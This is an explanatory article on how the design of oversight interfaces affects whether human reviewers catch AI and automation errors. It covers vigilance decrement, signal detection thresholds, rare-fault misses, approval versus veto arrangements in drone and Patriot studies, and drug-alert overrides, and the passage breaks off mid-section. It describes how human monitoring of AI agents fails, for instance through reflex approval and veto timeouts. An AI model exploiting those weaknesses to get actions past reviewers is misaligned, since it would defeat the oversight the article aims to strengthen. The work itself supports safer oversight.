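# How the design of oversight interfaces affects whether human reviewers catch AI errors

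## What a reviewer does and why attention lapses

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system produces or does and can stop or change it when something is wrong. For example, a radiologist might check an automated reading of a head scan, or a programmer might decide whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps on its own) may run a command on her computer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The person checking, called the reviewer, usually works at a screen, and the screen's design affects how many faults reviewers catch. The design determines what the reviewer sees, how often requests appear, and what happens when nobody answers.

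Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Someone has to monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. They measure success by how much less likely and less severe harm becomes. By that measure, a person who approves everything reduces no risk, even if they satisfy a rule that a human must be present.

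Reviewing an item involves three steps: noticing a possible fault, judging whether it is serious enough to act on, and intervening. Each step can fail on its own. A reviewer cannot notice a cue that the screen hides, shows too late or scatters over several windows. She may notice the cue but misread it, and Gaube and colleagues point out that her prior beliefs and the expected downsides of intervening both affect her judgment. Or she may judge correctly but lack the authority to stop the action, or find that it has already happened, as when an email has been sent. They warn that, in the worst case, an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Most experiments on missed errors deal with the first two steps, and the oldest come from wartime work on radar.

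### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. They had extensive training and every reason to care, but they missed more signals the longer they watched, as the National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

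Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes how Mackworth built a dull imitation of the job. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of its movements, it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between. Another group watched for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone, and after an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder. A last group had a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth told them to expect more signals at that point.

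Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, and then declined more slowly to the end of the two hours. The half-hour break restored performance completely. The telephone message also brought a sharp recovery, although waiting for it had lowered performance overall. Using the danger zone to tell people that a moment mattered made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of some 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) treat the telephone call more as an interruption than as encouragement. Mackworth's design cannot separate the two effects, because the same message both interrupted and encouraged people.

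Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. It can also affect people who supervise systems that rarely go wrong, such as operators monitoring drones through hours when little happens. The effect is well established, but its size is less certain than textbooks suggest. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies and found that the loss for stationary signals was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals, like Mackworth's pointer, produced larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. He also criticized most experimenters for giving participants too little practice and never properly measuring how well a fresh observer could see the signal. Designers can therefore expect some decline during a quiet watch, but they cannot estimate its size from Mackworth's results.

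### Habituation, automation bias and loss of practice

A reviewer who has just started can also miss a faulty item. Three other causes lead to missed errors, and people often confuse them with the vigilance decrement.

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated prompt or warning. The habituated reviewer sees too many events, whereas the radar operator saw too few. For example, a developer who has approved dozens of harmless commands from a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code may approve the next one without reading it. The two conditions may share a mechanism. Klein and Feltmate describe an older theory that habituation causes the vigilance decrement, because the brain responds less and less to each successive event, including the one that matters. They doubt that any single theory explains all the data. The distinction still matters for interface design, because fewer prompts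 would help the developer but might leave the radar operator with even less to respond to.

Automation bias is relying on a machine instead of checking for oneself. A reviewer may follow wrong advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In complacency, a related problem, the reviewer checks less because the system has usually been right. In an influential 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated the two as overlapping and traced both to where people direct their attention. Both can occur without a long shift or a stream of prompts. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that training reviewers, or showing them how confident the system is, has helped only inconsistently, though it also cites cases in which operators did catch a machine's mistakes.

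The last cause is loss of practice, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, and leaves them the rare, difficult cases in which they need that skill most. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists de-skilling as a side effect of AI support, separate from over-reliance and reduced situational awareness. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* points out the further irony that organisations often adopt an AI system because it should outdo human experts, and then appoint those same experts to oversee it. A de-skilled reviewer may be rested, sceptical and looking straight at a fault but still fail to recognise it, and paying more attention will not fix that.

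### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory, a mathematical framework psychologists use to analyze yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, clears up much of the confusion between these causes, which can't be told apart by counting missed errors.

Suppose a reviewer scores every action an AI agent proposes by how suspicious it looks to her. Faulty actions tend to score higher than sound ones, but some sound actions look odd and some faulty ones look innocent, so the two sets of scores overlap. The reviewer has to pick a threshold, stop everything above it and approve everything below. As *Beyond detection rate* explains, this gives four outcomes. Stopping a faulty action is a hit and approving one is a miss. Stopping a sound action is a false alarm and approving one is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of faulty actions that the reviewer stops, and the false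 alarm rate is the share of sound actions that she stops.

Suppose the scores of sound actions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of faulty ones follow N(2,1), the same curve moved two units to the right. Of 1,000 actions, 10 are faulty, so the prevalence of faults is 1%.

With a threshold of 1, the reviewer catches 84% of the faults, or about eight of the ten. She also stops 16% of the 990 sound actions, or about 157, so only one stop in twenty is justified. Raising her threshold to 2 reduces the false alarms to about 23, but she then catches only 50% of the faults.

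Her eyesight and knowledge are the same in both cases. The theory's measure of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual formula, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Her hit rate falls from 84% at the first threshold to 50% at the second, but d′ is 2 at both: 1 − (−1) at the first and 0 − (−2) at the second.

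Poor discrimination is a different trouble. Move the curves closer together, so that d′ is 1, and a reviewer who still wants to catch 84% of the faults must stop 495 sound actions. With a d′ of 3 she could catch the same 84% and stop only 23. Better information on the screen, or more expertise in the chair, moves the curves apart. Telling the reviewer to be more careful probably just moves the threshold. (The vocabulary can mislead here. A reviewer who waves things through looks lax, but in the theory's terms she has a high threshold, because she demands a lot of evidence before she stops anything.)

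### Why a good reviewer may miss nine faults in ten

Where should the threshold go? That depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Imagine raising the threshold t by a tiny amount. The sound actions that score right at t now go through, which saves some false alarms. The faulty actions that score right at t go through as well, which adds some misses. At the best threshold the saving exactly equals the loss:

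990 × φ(t) × (cost of a false alarm) = 10 × φ(t − 2) × (cost of a miss)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, which is proportional to e^(−t²/2). Let b stand for the odds that an item is sound (990 to 10, or 99) times the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Rearranging gives φ(t − 2)/φ(t) = b. The left side simplifies to e^(2t − 2), so 2t − 2 = ln(b), and the threshold with the lowest total cost is

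t = 1 + ln(b)/2

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, b is 99, its logarithm is about 4.6, and the best threshold is about 3.3. A reviewer who sets it there catches only about 10% of the faults, even though she is doing the job as well as anyone can. In a thousand actions she makes about 9.5 mistakes, counting both misses and false alarms, compared with 10 if she approved everything unread. A reviewer with a threshold of 1 would seem more diligent but would make nearly 160.

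| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Faults caught, of 10 | Sound actions stopped, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 16 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 158 |
| 1,000 | −0.2 | 9.8 | 556 |

A reviewer may miss many faults because faults are rare and stopping an action is burdensome, rather than because she is careless. When an agent can delete a database, a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. But the reviewer may give more weight to the false alarm, because it takes up her time at once, while a miss may hurt somebody else next month. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, and such targets raise her threshold for stopping an action. An interface that makes it quick and easy to stop an action and look closer should lower it. Raising d′ helps even when misses and false alarms count equally.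 With a d′ of 3, the same calculation gives a best threshold of about 3.0, at which the reviewer catches nearly half the faults and stops roughly one sound action in the thousand.

The model is a simplification, and Teichner refused to use it for vigilance data. He objected that it assumes the observer knows how common the signals are. He also objected that it needs a fair number of false alarms to give reliable estimates, whereas people on watch make very few, a problem that has persisted.

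### What changes during a long watch

In these terms, a falling hit rate on Mackworth's clock could mean that as people tire, their d′ shrinks or their threshold rises. Researchers have argued over this since 1963, when, according to Klein and Feltmate, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the threshold rises, and Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of discrimination. In the 1970s Parasuraman tried to reconcile these findings by proposing that discrimination suffers only when events come fast and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 a pooled analysis of 138 experimental conditions found losses of discrimination in the great majority of them, across many kinds of task.

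Those losses may be partly an illusion. When false alarms are already close to zero, a rising threshold lowers only the hits, so the formula gives a smaller d′ even if discrimination hasn't changed. A third possibility is that the person isn't looking for some stretches, and newer methods try to measure such lapses separately. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that one study of this type found a higher threshold, weaker discrimination and more lapses, while later ones confirmed only the higher threshold and the increase in lapses. Klein and Feltmate still think it unwarranted to rule out a real loss of discrimination in every kind of watch.

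One explanation is that the threshold rises because observers adjust sensibly to how rare signals are. They start by overestimating how many there will be, perhaps because the practice session contained plenty, and report less often as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this explanation. If it is right, some of what looks like fatigue is this adjustment.

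### When faults are rare

People miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch in which little happens. This is called the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a task resembling airport baggage screening. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the image in such a task stays on the screen until the person chooses to move on, whereas the signals in classic vigilance experiments, such as Mackworth's skip, were brief. This difference matters for oversight because a request for approval also generally stays on the screen until the reviewer answers.

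Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with a twist. Twenty people searched 1,400 displays of everyday objects for a tool. Among those who worked under the usual rules, misses rose from 10% when tools appeared in half the displays to 19% at one display in ten and 31% at one in fifty. False alarms fell at the same time, from 0.70% to 0.22% and then 0.06%. Put these averages into the formula for d′ and it comes out at about 3.7 in all three conditions, which is just what a moving threshold would produce. (The last figure rests on only about six false alarms, so it is a rough one.)

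The other half of the participants could press a key to take back their previous answer. They missed 4%, 10% and 10% of targets, and the difference between common and rare targets was no longer statistically significant. Nearly all the corrections fixed misses, so these participants had seen the tool but had already answered "no". An undo button might let a reviewer who clicks through requests quickly correct a fair share of her misses, provided the action can still be undone.

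Researchers disagree about how far that explanation goes. When Wolfe's group penalised people for answering too fast, people slowed down but still missed rare targets at a high rate. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the group tried seven remedies, and only short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right raised detection. The bursts also raised false alarms, so they may only have brought people's threshold for reporting a target back down. Eye-tracking studies suggest that hasty responses explain only some of the misses, since observers often never look directly at a rare target and sometimes reject it when they do.

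Professionals can also miss more targets when targets are rare. The trade-press report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe in which readers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common in the set. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy, and they point out that a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while their own participants took less than three. Players of an airport-scanner game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reviewers can therefore miss more faults of a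 particular kind than the overall fault rate would suggest, because each kind is rarer than faults in general.

The newest account again attributes missed targets to lapses of attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People's minds wandered more when targets were rare, at least on displays that contained a target, and people whose minds had wandered missed more targets. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, prevalence added little to predictions of misses.

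Dewis and colleagues did not expect so strong a result and interpret it cautiously. The models that left out prevalence often performed only slightly better than the others, and they conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect. Another reason for caution is that they controlled prevalence but had to rely on people's own reports of mind wandering, and someone who has just struggled with a display may be more likely to say that her mind was elsewhere. If anything, they suspect that they underestimated the effect, because asking people every few searches whether their minds have wandered is likely to bring their attention back to the task.

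## What happens if the reviewer does nothing: approval, veto and default acceptance

A distracted reviewer may not answer, or may press whichever button takes the least effort. What happens next depends on the interface. Suppose the reviewer is on the phone when an AI agent clearing out a company's storage proposes to delete a folder. The folder looks like an old duplicate but holds the only copy of last year's invoices.

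Under manual control, the agent can point out the folder, but only the reviewer can delete it. The invoices are safe while she talks, but she can still lose them later if she only glances at the folder before deleting it.

Under management by consent, the agent prepares to delete a folder and waits for the reviewer's approval. If she doesn't answer, the folder isn't deleted, and the agent may do nothing until she comes back.

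Under management by exception, the agent announces that it will delete the folder in 30 seconds unless the reviewer vetoes the deletion. She is on the phone for another minute, so the agent deletes the folder and the invoices in it before she hangs up.

An interface can also ask for approval with the "approve" button already selected. Pressing Enter then deletes the folder, even if the reviewer only meant to close the window. If the designer adds a timer that presses the button for her, the window still asks for approval, but the folder is deleted unless she objects, which is management by exception again.

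| Arrangement | If the reviewer does nothing | How a faulty action gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Nothing happens | She makes the mistake herself |
| Management by consent | The action waits | She approves it |
| Preselected approval | The action waits | She approves it, perhaps with a stray keypress |
| Management by exception | The action goes ahead | She accepts it, or fails to veto it in time |

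Engineers often place such arrangements on a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, reproduced in Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts without involving her. At level 5 the computer acts only if she approves, while at level 6 it acts unless she vetoes the action within a limited time. If she does nothing, the action therefore goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. At level 7 the computer acts and notifies her afterwards, roughly as a coding agent does once its user has switched on automatic approval. The scale has no separate level for preselected buttons because it ranks who decides, not how much effort each answer takes.

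### What an unanswered request costs

The example reviewer from the previous section catches 84% of faults and wrongly stops 16% of sound actions. She again faces 1,000 actions, 10 of them faulty, but now fails to answer one request in five before time runs out.

Under management by exception, 3.3 of the ten faults go ahead, two because the reviewer never answered and 1.3 because she judged them sound. Under consent, only the 1.3 go ahead, but the 198 sound actions she leaves unanswered all have to wait.

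Consent therefore prevents two faults at the price of 198 delays, or 99 delays for each fault, which is just the ratio of sound actions to faulty ones. More generally, let p be the prevalence of faults, M the cost of letting a faulty action through and D the cost of holding up a sound one. An unanswered request should block the action when

p × M > (1 − p) × D

If 1% of actions are faulty, blocking by default is better only when a fault does more than 99 times as much harm as a delay. Wrongly deleting the only copy of the invoices surely meets that threshold, but renaming a temporary file probably doesn't. The reviewer's skill doesn't affect the threshold, because her silence carries no information about the action.

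The calculation assumes that she misses requests at random and judges the rest equally well under both arrangements. Neither assumption is very safe. People tend to miss requests when they are busy, and if faults cluster in the same busy periods, management by exception will do worse than calculated. She might also check more carefully if she knows that nothing will run without her approval, at least for the first few dozen requests.

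Preselected answers need a different calculation, because the person does respond. Imagine an electronic prescribing form that opens with a usual dose filled in. In a share s of cases the doctor leaves that dose without thinking about it, and otherwise she chooses as she would have done on an empty form. If the preselected dose suits a share q of patients, and the doctor working alone would get a share a right, then

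share of correct doses = s × q + (1 − s) × a

Compared with an empty form, a default changes the doctor's accuracy by s × (q − a), where s is the share of cases in which she leaves the default alone, q is how often the default is right, and a is how often she is right on her own. The default raises her accuracy if it is right more often than she is and lowers it if it is right less often. Suppose she is right 90% of the time on her own and leaves the default alone in half of cases. A default that suits 96% of patients raises her accuracy to 93%, and one that suits 70% lowers it to 80%. The effect grows with s, so who chooses the default and how well they choose it matter more when people accept defaults readily.

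However, even a default that is good on average is wrong for an unusual patient, such as one with failing kidneys, who gets the wrong dose whenever the doctor leaves it unchanged. The same problem is worse in oversight. If 1% of an agent's actions are faulty, a preselected "approve" is right 99% of the time but wrong for every action the reviewer is there to catch.

### Approval against veto in drone experiments

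Much of the experimental work comes from military research on whether one person could supervise several drones. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people manage up to four simulated drones under manual control, consent or exception, and also varied how accurate the computer's advice was. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, report that consent appeared to give the highest performance scores, the most trust and the best ratings of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next). Less reliable automation reduced trust as the number of drones grew, although trust improved when operators took an active part in planning and deciding.

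It is less clear whether that result holds up. Ruff and other colleagues ran a follow-up in 2004, and later papers describe its findings differently. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite both experiments as showing that consent works better than exception, whereas Cummings and Mitchell write that the follow-up found no difference. They also object that both experiments assigned one level of automation to the whole job, from steering the aircraft to running the mission. The experiments therefore can't show whether an operator who did well under consent did so because the computer had taken over the flying or because she had to approve the important decisions.

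Cummings and Mitchell tried to avoid this problem by automating the flying for everyone. Twelve people (students, trainee officers and serving military personnel) each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Three people used each of four versions of the screen. In the manual version, a text table listed targets and deadlines, and the operator armed and fired the weapons. The "passive" version showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline. The "active" version added forecasts of busy periods and suggested which deadlines to postpone. In the "super-active" version, the computer armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it.

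*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the veto in more detail. Up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, a box appeared beside the drone's timeline. It showed the target, the planned action and a countdown, in red for firing and yellow for arming.

Each operator worked through two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and the other with 13, some of them bunched together. Occasionally headquarters cancelled a target by sending a red chat message with a warning sound, and the operator then had to make sure that no drone fired on that target. There were nominally two such cancellations in the quieter session and three in the busier one.

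Operators destroyed one cancelled target in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones. Operators with the veto box made more of these errors than those with the passive or active screens, and Cummings and Mitchell take this as evidence of automation bias. They think the operators were content to let the computer arm and fire without checking each shot against the updated orders.

The evidence for that is weak. With three people per screen and eight errors in all, the differences between the screens were not statistically significant. People under manual control also made more errors than the two middle groups, and trust in automatic firing can't explain their mistakes, because they fired the weapons themselves. Perhaps they had too much to do. The effect of workload is better supported, and it matters for veto windows because a window that is long enough when little is happening may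 be too short when several things go wrong at once.

People with the veto box scored highest for understanding the current situation, though the overall difference between the four screens was only marginal. (Cummings and Mitchell write that these scores came from questions in the chat window, while Mitchell and colleagues write that they came from an observer's ratings.) The drones also spent less time waiting for them than for people using the other screens. So it seems a person can follow events quite well and still miss the one message that calls for a veto.

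The layout may have contributed. The veto box showed the target and the countdown, but the reason for a veto had arrived in a chat window elsewhere on the screen, possibly several minutes earlier. The operator had to connect the two before the countdown ended. Displaying the cancellation inside the box would have spared her that step, although a computer with that information could have held fire without a veto.

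Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may not be acceptable where a wrong automatic action would do serious harm, such as releasing a weapon, but could suit reconnaissance. This conclusion fits the formula above, and it holds whether or not their operators were biased, because under a veto arrangement the system acts whenever the operator fails to step in.

### Approving without checking

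Requiring consent stops a faulty action when the reviewer doesn't respond, but not when she approves it by reflex. In the earlier example, a reviewer who approves every request she answers would stop only two faults in ten, the two she didn't answer.

In 2006, Dunlap and colleagues were developing a system to control groups of armed drones. The computer proposed a plan, including routes and targets, and the operator could accept it, reject it or submit another. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, the operators got used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals". Under the higher levels of automation, they attacked more things that weren't targets. In Cummings's laboratory work from 2004, people were also likely to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system was unreliable.

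Having to give consent didn't protect these operators from complacency. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that it could also overload someone supervising several drones, since she must approve every action before it happens.

The active screen in the four-drone experiment was hardly a test of consent. They cite the experiment as evidence that performance can fall sharply under consent, and Cummings and Mitchell describe it in similar terms. People with that screen did score worst of all in the busier session, but the computer only suggested postponing certain deadlines and never carried out the suggestion, even if the operator agreed. The operator had to request the delay herself, and headquarters could refuse.

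The problem seems to have come more from the forecasts. The screen highlighted likely bottlenecks up to 15 minutes ahead. Those in the next five minutes were very likely to occur and the later ones much less so, but operators under pressure treated them all as equally likely. They kept trying to rearrange the whole schedule and neglected what was happening in front of them. People with the plain timeline, which had no forecasts, did better. Adding advice to an approval screen gives reviewers something else to attend to, and if the advice doesn't show how uncertain it is, the screen may be better without it.

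### When waiting is the danger

In collision avoidance, a delay can be fatal, whereas in the earlier examples it seemed the less harmful mistake. Crewed airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and the pilot has five seconds to respond. For a drone pilot on the ground, the satellite link may add up to two seconds of delay.

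Kenny and Fern, in *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, had six licensed pilots fly a simulated drone through the crowded airspace around Los Angeles. Each pilot flew four 45-minute missions with different controls. To follow a traffic warning in the manual condition, the pilot had to click on the next point of the route, type in a new altitude and confirm it. Another condition offered a supposedly quicker control, modelled on a cockpit knob. Under management by exception, a box showed the proposed altitude with buttons to accept or reject it, and if the pilot did neither within five seconds, the drone changed altitude anyway. In the last condition, the drone always followed the warning automatically.

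Pilots took 10.8 seconds on average to respond under manual control, 12.2 with the knob and 3.5 with the box. They complied correctly with 74% of the warnings under manual control, 64% with the knob and 90% with the box. Those who ignored a warning sometimes thought no collision would occur. Others turned when they should have climbed or descended, or entered the wrong altitude by accident. With the knob, pilots often started changing course before any warning came, because they felt the change took too long to make afterwards.

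The timer probably explains little of the improvement. Pilots answered 96% of the warnings that came with the box, so the timer could have decided only a few. Kenny and Fern suggest that slow pilots contributed to the high compliance by letting the time run out, but most of the gain more likely came from replacing several clicks and some typing with one button. If so, an ordinary request for approval might have worked nearly as well, except on the few occasions when nobody answered, which would matter most in real flight.

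The experiment didn't test whether pilots could catch a bad instruction, because the computer's proposal always followed the warning and obeying the warning counted as correct. The button would presumably make bad advice as easy to accept as good advice.

### The Patriot shootdowns

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of Patriot, an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it, so in effect a single switch determines whether it fires when the operator does nothing. Hawley, an army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, had warned against the automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people.

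Accounts differ on whether the Tornado shootdown was a failure to veto. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe both cases as management by exception, with about 15 seconds to veto, and blame automation bias, confusing displays and poor training. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), however, the battery's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the crew. They sent the radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched. On this account, the crew mistakenly approved the launch rather than merely failing to object to it.

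The Ministry of Defence found that if the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, which might have saved the aircraft. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They also had little to check the computer against, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the battery lacked one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's own identification system had a fault that its pilots didn't know about. A reviewer in that position can't catch the error by studying the screen more carefully, because the screen shows an enemy missile.

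The F-18 case comes closer to a failure of the interface. According to Hawley, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired after the Tornado incident, so they put the launchers on standby and left the system in automatic mode. No missile could leave until someone made a launcher ready again. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires, and the first one available did. The missile detected no ballistic missile where it was heading and locked on to the F-18.

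The commanders had improvised a consent step from a setting made for another purpose, and the command that gave consent sounded like a command to get ready. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An approval screen has the same weakness if "continue" sometimes opens the next page and sometimes carries out the action.

Official investigators give the interface only part of the blame. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists three shortfalls: the identification system for friendly aircraft performed very badly, the air defence systems shared too little information, and Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly matched to conditions in Iraq. It cautions that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The Ministry of Defence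 names eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including overly broad criteria for recognising a missile, the rules for opening fire and the crew's training, but not the display.

Hawley mainly blames misplaced trust and inadequate training, and writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He also faults the design, because the automatic mode gave operators very few points at which they could influence a decision. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Patriot as its case study of organisational policy and takes its lesson about interfaces from aviation. All this suggests that a clearer screen might well have prevented the loss of the F-18, but would have helped the Tornado much less unless it had also given the Patriot crew better information.

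Patriot's default was badly suited to the war in Iraq. The Defense Science Board notes that the system's largely automatic operation made sense for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq it faced nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Of the 11 engagements Hawley counts, two, or almost one in five, destroyed friendly aircraft. When enemy missiles are this rare, a system can produce that share of friendly fire even if it misjudges only a tiny fraction of friendly flights.

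The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over what a battery does. The Air Force had already gone further during the war. After the second shootdown, it required Patriot crews to get its specific authorisation before firing, which replaced the veto with consent from a distant headquarters. There were no more ballistic missiles to engage after that, but Hawley points out that they often arrive too soon for a crew to ask permission, so the new rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

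## Frequent alerts in hospitals and web browsers

Doctors answer safety messages all day, whereas Patriot crews made only a handful of firing decisions in the whole war. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied clinics in and around New York where a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, for example that a flu vaccine was due, and about 1,000 drug-safety alerts. Although the software is checking the doctor's work here, rather than the reverse, the doctor still has to decide repeatedly whether a usually unimportant message matters this time, much like a developer answering an agent's permission prompts.

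### How a drug alert works

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic clarithromycin for a patient who already takes simvastatin for high cholesterol. Together the two drugs can cause muscle breakdown and kidney damage. The hospital's software compares the new order with the patient's medication list, finds the pair in a database of known interactions, and opens an alert over the order form. The doctor can't finish the order until she responds. She can accept the alert, by cancelling the antibiotic or stopping the simvastatin, or press a button to override it. If she overrides it, many systems ask her to pick a reason from a list or type one in.

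Some systems show the alert as soon as the doctor picks the drug, while others wait until she signs a whole batch of orders. By then she has already chosen the doses and may be able to dismiss several alerts with one click.

When a doctor overrides a drug alert, the reason field is supposed to make her think and to leave a record for the pharmacist or a court. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected three million interaction alerts from ten American sites and found that the field does neither very reliably. Two sites required a reason. At the others, doctors gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides, depending on the site. One site offered 100 reasons, and seven of the ten offered some that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". Doctors chose irrelevant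 reasons about 85,000 times.

The most common kind of reason, at 40% of those given, was a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions. At nine of the ten sites, the doctor then had to order the monitoring test separately and might forget. Wright and colleagues recommend putting the test order in the alert window, along with the patient's latest relevant results. The results would give the doctor a basis for judging the alert, which a pair of drug names doesn't provide.

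### Why an override isn't necessarily a mistake

Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an overall override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. A smaller review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%.

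These figures are a poor guide to how many dangerous prescriptions get through, because many of the alerts don't call for any action. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, reviewers judged that only one alert in eleven justified doing something before the patient's next regular visit. At that rate, ten of every 110 alerts matter. A doctor who accepts only those ten has an override rate of 91% and a hit rate of 100%. A doctor who accepts ten irrelevant alerts and overrides the rest has the same override rate but a hit rate of zero.

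Distinguishing appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones requires going through patients' charts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) covers 23 studies, many of which did this. Reviewers judged between 63% and 100% of allergy overrides appropriate, usually because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. For drug interactions the range was 0% to 95%, which is too wide to be very informative. Raters within each study mostly agreed with one another, so the spread probably comes from differences in which alerts the hospitals showed and what each team counted as appropriate. The newer review by O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with inappropriate overrides making up between 3% and over 90% of the total.

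Inappropriate overrides do seem to matter. CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, summarises a study of intensive care in which about four in five overrides were appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. If both figures hold, inappropriate overrides made up about 60% of those linked to actual or potential harm (0.2 × 6 = 1.2, against 0.8 for the appropriate ones).

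Sometimes a single bad rule produces many of the unnecessary alerts. At the teaching hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts in the "very severe" category. Half of all the alerts concerned one combination of two blood thinners. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The software produced too many alerts partly because it looked for overlapping prescriptions across too wide a period.

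### More alerts, or the same alert again?

People usually attribute high override rates to "alert fatigue", a term that covers at least two ideas. One is overload, where a doctor has too much to sort through and most of it is uninformative. The other is habituation to an alert the doctor has seen many times. Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the two using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians.

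Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits were no less likely to accept alerts. However, the likelihood of accepting any given reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year.

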